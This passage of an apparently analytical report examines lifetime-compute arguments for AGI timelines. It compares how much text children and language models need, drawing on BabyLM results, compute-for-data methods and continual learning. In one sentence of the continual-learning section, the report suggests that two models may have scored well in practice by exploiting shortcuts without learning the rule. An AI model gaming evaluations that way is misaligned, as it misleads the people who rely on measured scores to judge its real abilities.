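A defender who predicted AGI within five years of a threshold has already been wrong about two thresholds. For a childhood at Moravec's rate, the five years ended in 2022, when the best model could do tasks lasting half a minute. For a childhood at Carlsmith's rate, they ended in October 2026, when AI systems could do far more but were still not AGI. In the earlier example, the defender gave AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving in time and the critic gave it 20 percent. If both had used those probabilities for the first threshold and then, after the defender lost, for the second, the critic would have given the actual outcomes about 7 times the probability that the defender did.

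On Garfinkel's looser wording, the first bet still fails, but the second succeeds just before its deadline. The third bet, which runs from GPT-4's crossing, has succeeded with more than a year to spare. These results count systems trained with more compute than the threshold amount. If step (c) means that the threshold amount itself should be enough, Qwen3-8B is the relevant comparison, and the second bet fails on either wording.

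A shorter limit makes the evidence against the argument much stronger. One year after each of the first three thresholds was crossed, the best systems could do tasks lasting a few minutes at most. With a ten-year limit, no lifetime threshold could be judged until 2027, when the ten years for the lowest one end.

The limit for the third threshold ends in March 2028. *METR Time Horizons* projects that, if growth continues at its present pace, models will have horizons of about six months in early 2028 and pass human level later that year or in 2029. On that forecast, AGI would probably come slightly too late for GPT-4's threshold but well within five years of Grok 4's.

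## How much more experience machines need than people

Megatron-Turing NLG is the first language model known to have used more compute than a human brain does during childhood, at the rate Carlsmith estimates. It learned from 270 billion tokens of text, which is about 2,000 times as many words as a child takes in by the age of 13. A machine that does as much computation as a child's brain may therefore need far more experience to reach the same skill. Researchers use the term "data efficiency" for a learner's ability to learn from few examples, regardless of how much compute it uses.

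### Words heard and tokens read

Children in the United States take in fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million over 13 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion tokens. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that is 11.5 trillion words, or 115,000 times a child's 100 million. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which by the same conversion is roughly 280,000 times a child's total. The gap for these recent models is therefore more than five orders of magnitude, larger than the three or four that people often quote, as *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) does.

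These ratios exaggerate how slowly machines learn, because Llama 3 also learned programming, chemistry and dozens of languages. To compare data efficiency fairly, researchers have to choose a skill and measure how much text a person and a model each need to learn it.

Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience, such as sight, touch and other people's reactions, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) says all such comparisons are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It adds that children pick up speech without lessons, whereas language models learn from writing, a recent invention that people have to be taught. The model has some advantages too. Wilcox and colleagues point out that it gets text already divided into units, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

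Extra senses may not explain the whole gap. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that models also fall behind people on purely verbal tasks. It hypothesizes that the order of a person's experiences carries information that models lose when developers shuffle their training text. Giving small models pictures as well as text has mostly not helped, but this shows only that current networks make poor use of pictures.

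A brain also does much more computation per word. At Carlsmith's rate, it performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10^15 for each of 100 million words. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per word in training. It was therefore trained on 115,000 times as many words as a child gets, with less than a thousandth of the computation on each, and used about 90 times a child's total computation. The comparison is loose because most of the brain's work goes into seeing, moving and other tasks besides language. Still, it raises the possibility that a machine could need fewer words if it did more computation on each.

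### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and choose their own network and training method. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

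The first winner scored 85 percent, while Llama 2, a much larger model trained on far more text, scored 84. The best entry was a few points below people. So for basic English grammar, the gap in data between machines and people nearly disappears. On language-understanding tasks, though, the winner scored 78 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.

However, the winner had trained on its text more than 450 times, for a total of 45 billion words. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to about the level of other leading entries. Even 20 passes is more repetition than a child gets, since a child hears most sentences once. The organisers therefore limited entrants to ten passes in 2025.

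*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for that year. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design on the overall average. Models still trailed people on the language-understanding tasks, and one paper found that they were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

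Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical even about grammar. They conclude that models trained on a realistic, child-sized amount of text generally score below people, and note that little of this text is what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up about 10 percent of the 2024 winner's training data. They also cite the objection that people can judge a single sentence, while the test always lets the model compare two.

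Progress since then is hard to see. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the new edition's leaderboard was 80.75 percent on 6 May 2026. That is lower than the best score in 2023, but the entrants had a limit on passes through the training data, and the competition was still open.

These models also used very little compute. The organisers' 100-million-word baseline has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats, which takes roughly 10^18 FLOP. A child's brain would do more than 300,000 times as much computation by age 13. BabyLM models therefore train on about as many words as a child encounters but with far less compute, while the models that passed the lifetime compute thresholds trained on many more words than a child encounters.

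*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training FLOP and score. In 2025, when the challenge capped how many times models could repeat the training data, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between the two in either text-only track.

### Replacing text with compute

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit shrinks quickly. With too many passes, or too large a network, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

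In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much better a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of data, about one and a half childhoods' worth of words. With standard methods, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this by raising the penalty on large parameter values to up to 30 times the usual setting, which makes memorising harder. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble.

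Kim and colleagues trained five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, which together did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. If each network made 16 passes through the text, as their method implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation a developer would normally use on so little text, but about a three-thousandth of a child's total. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large networks and estimated that the method could at most match the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much text.

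In their results, the standard recipe reaches a loss of 3.75 on 200 million tokens. Unlimited compute would lower the loss to 3.17 on the same tokens, while unlimited text would lower it to about 1.9. So unlimited compute would close about a third of the gap, at least with this method.

Other methods have produced smaller gains:

| Method | Text available | Worth how much more text? | Cost in compute |
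|---|---|---|---|
| One large network, strong penalty (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times | About 10^19 FLOP |
| Five such networks (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | About 10^20 FLOP |
| Unlimited networks, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.2 times | Unlimited |
| Hiding random words during training | 200–400 million tokens | A further 1.3 times | About double per step |
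| Reusing the same layers many times | About 13 million tokens | Not measured; average score rises from 45.1 to 46.2 | Higher, with fewer parameters |

The word-hiding result comes from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Xu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Giving the ordinary models a strong enough penalty removed most of the large advantage that diffusion models had seemed to have in learning from scarce text. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that reusing layers helped up to 16 repetitions, and that more made the model slightly worse.

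Researchers disagree about whether such gains last as models grow. Kim and colleagues tried up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict a roughly constant advantage beyond that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the value of repeated text:

value in new tokens = D × (1 + R)

Here D is the number of different tokens available, and R is the most that unlimited repetition can add, as a multiple of D. R falls as the network gets larger and as it gets more text per parameter. With their fitted values, a network of 600 million parameters could get about 28 times the value of a single pass from a child's 130 million tokens. A network of 7 billion parameters with 140 billion tokens would get only about 2.5 times. The two teams tested different methods, since Qin and colleagues trained no ensembles. Both extrapolate a long way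 when they discuss models the size of Llama 3.

But even with the 28-fold figure, a childhood of words is equivalent to only 3.6 billion tokens, about 1/4,000 of what Llama 3 was trained on. None of these experiments used anything like a brain's compute per word, so they can't rule out that some other method would do much better with that much compute.

### Learning after training ends

A person keeps learning in a new job, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Continual learning aims to let a system keep learning while people use it.

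Some models accept prompts of a million tokens, about 770,000 words, which is what a child hears in six weeks to five months. The model can use this material immediately, without further training. But the ability to learn from a prompt seems to require a lot of training text. Charpentier and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably test the BabyLM models this way. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or as many words as a child would hear in 20 to 40 childhoods.

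Models that can learn from new material still seem to get less out of it than people do. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), AI agents answered more questions about a game opening correctly as they saw more tutorials, but they still scored lower than people, who often needed only one good video. The study included too few people to estimate the size of the gap.

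*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models that chose their own goals to practise and then took a test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during practice, but their scores dropped significantly on the test, where most of the models did worse than people. One explanation is that these two models had found ways to score well in practice without learning the underlying rule. People averaged only 0.15 on problems unlike the practice ones, against 0.64 on familiar ones, so the human standard on unfamiliar problems isn't very high. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

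When developers continue training a model, it can learn new things from much less data than it needed at first. Kim and colleagues took a small Llama model already trained on a wide range of text and gave it 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, slightly more than a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from better settings, which the comparison model didn't get, and the ensemble takes eight times as much computing power to run.

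Learning from human feedback has improved by a similar amount. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce the preferred kind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that updates itself as the choices come in and selects the comparisons predicted to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. However, the system was adjusting abilities the model already had, not learning them from scratch.

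### Does slow learning matter?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this definition, a system that needs 100,000 childhoods of text is unintelligent even if it ends up with more skills than any person. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) finds that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. Some sceptics of scaling conclude that a compute threshold does not measure what matters most, because a larger training run adds skills without making the system learn faster.

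This conclusion follows easily from Chollet's definition, but this report defines AGI by the work a system can do, so slow learning matters only if it keeps the system from doing that work. The sceptics' better argument is that it often will. Jobs change, and much of what an employee knows is never written down, so a slow learner can't get enough examples.

The opposing view is that a machine has other ways to become competent. It can read far more than a person, and its developer can copy the trained model as often as the available chips allow. If a million copies of Llama 3 are in use, its training text comes to about 11 million words per copy, a tenth of what a person encounters in childhood. The machine can also learn the details of a job from its prompt.

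Mathematics supports this view. Nobody had a worked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem to learn from, so in one sense data was extremely scarce. But OpenAI's agents could try an enormous number of ideas, and computers can check a proof. A system that can try many ideas and have them checked can produce its own experience, and slow learning then mainly requires more compute.

For other kinds of work, nobody can produce the experience so easily. Suppose a trainee learns how one factory runs from a million words of conversation and documents. A learner that needs 1,000 times as much would need a billion words about that factory, which don't exist and which a larger training run wouldn't supply. AI agents have much shorter time horizons on real work inside AI companies than on tests, which fits this pattern, though other differences between the tests and real work could explain part of the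 gap.

A prompt helps a model only to the extent that the model can already interpret it. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a user and a system, that if the prompt conveys too little of what the user wants, no amount of data can fully eliminate the resulting shortfall.

So the sceptics are probably wrong that human-level work in general requires human-like learning. Their case is much stronger for work that depends on local knowledge and gives slow or ambiguous feedback, and AGI would have to do a lot of that work.

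### Which kind of learning the threshold is for

"Enough compute for human-level learning" can mean enough for a system to match human *learning*, reaching a person's level of skill with the same amount of experience. It can also mean enough to match human *performance*, using as much experience as the system's developers can find or generate.

Lifetime estimates assume a learner that goes through childhood once, with a child's experience, so Carey's conditions include an algorithm about as data-efficient as the brain. With such an algorithm, the compute might be modest. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes expects books, videos and virtual environments to supply nearly all the experience it would need. With current methods, the required compute could be infinite. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models trained on a limited amount of text level off at a loss far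 above what more text would achieve, however much compute is used.

The compute needed to match human performance is calculated differently. It is the amount of experience multiplied by the compute spent on each piece, so a machine that learns slowly can still succeed if the experience exists and someone can pay to process it. This total has no fixed relation to the compute a brain uses during childhood. Learning grammar may take a tiny fraction of what a brain uses, while learning to run a company may take far more compute than anyone has spent. The experience needed to learn to run a company may also not exist in any form a machine can train on.

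Step (c) predicts performance, but the threshold in step (a) comes from a brain and doesn't justify that prediction by itself. To connect the two steps, a forecaster has to show either that researchers will soon find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain, or that enough experience is available to make up for a less efficient algorithm and the extra compute still fits under the threshold.
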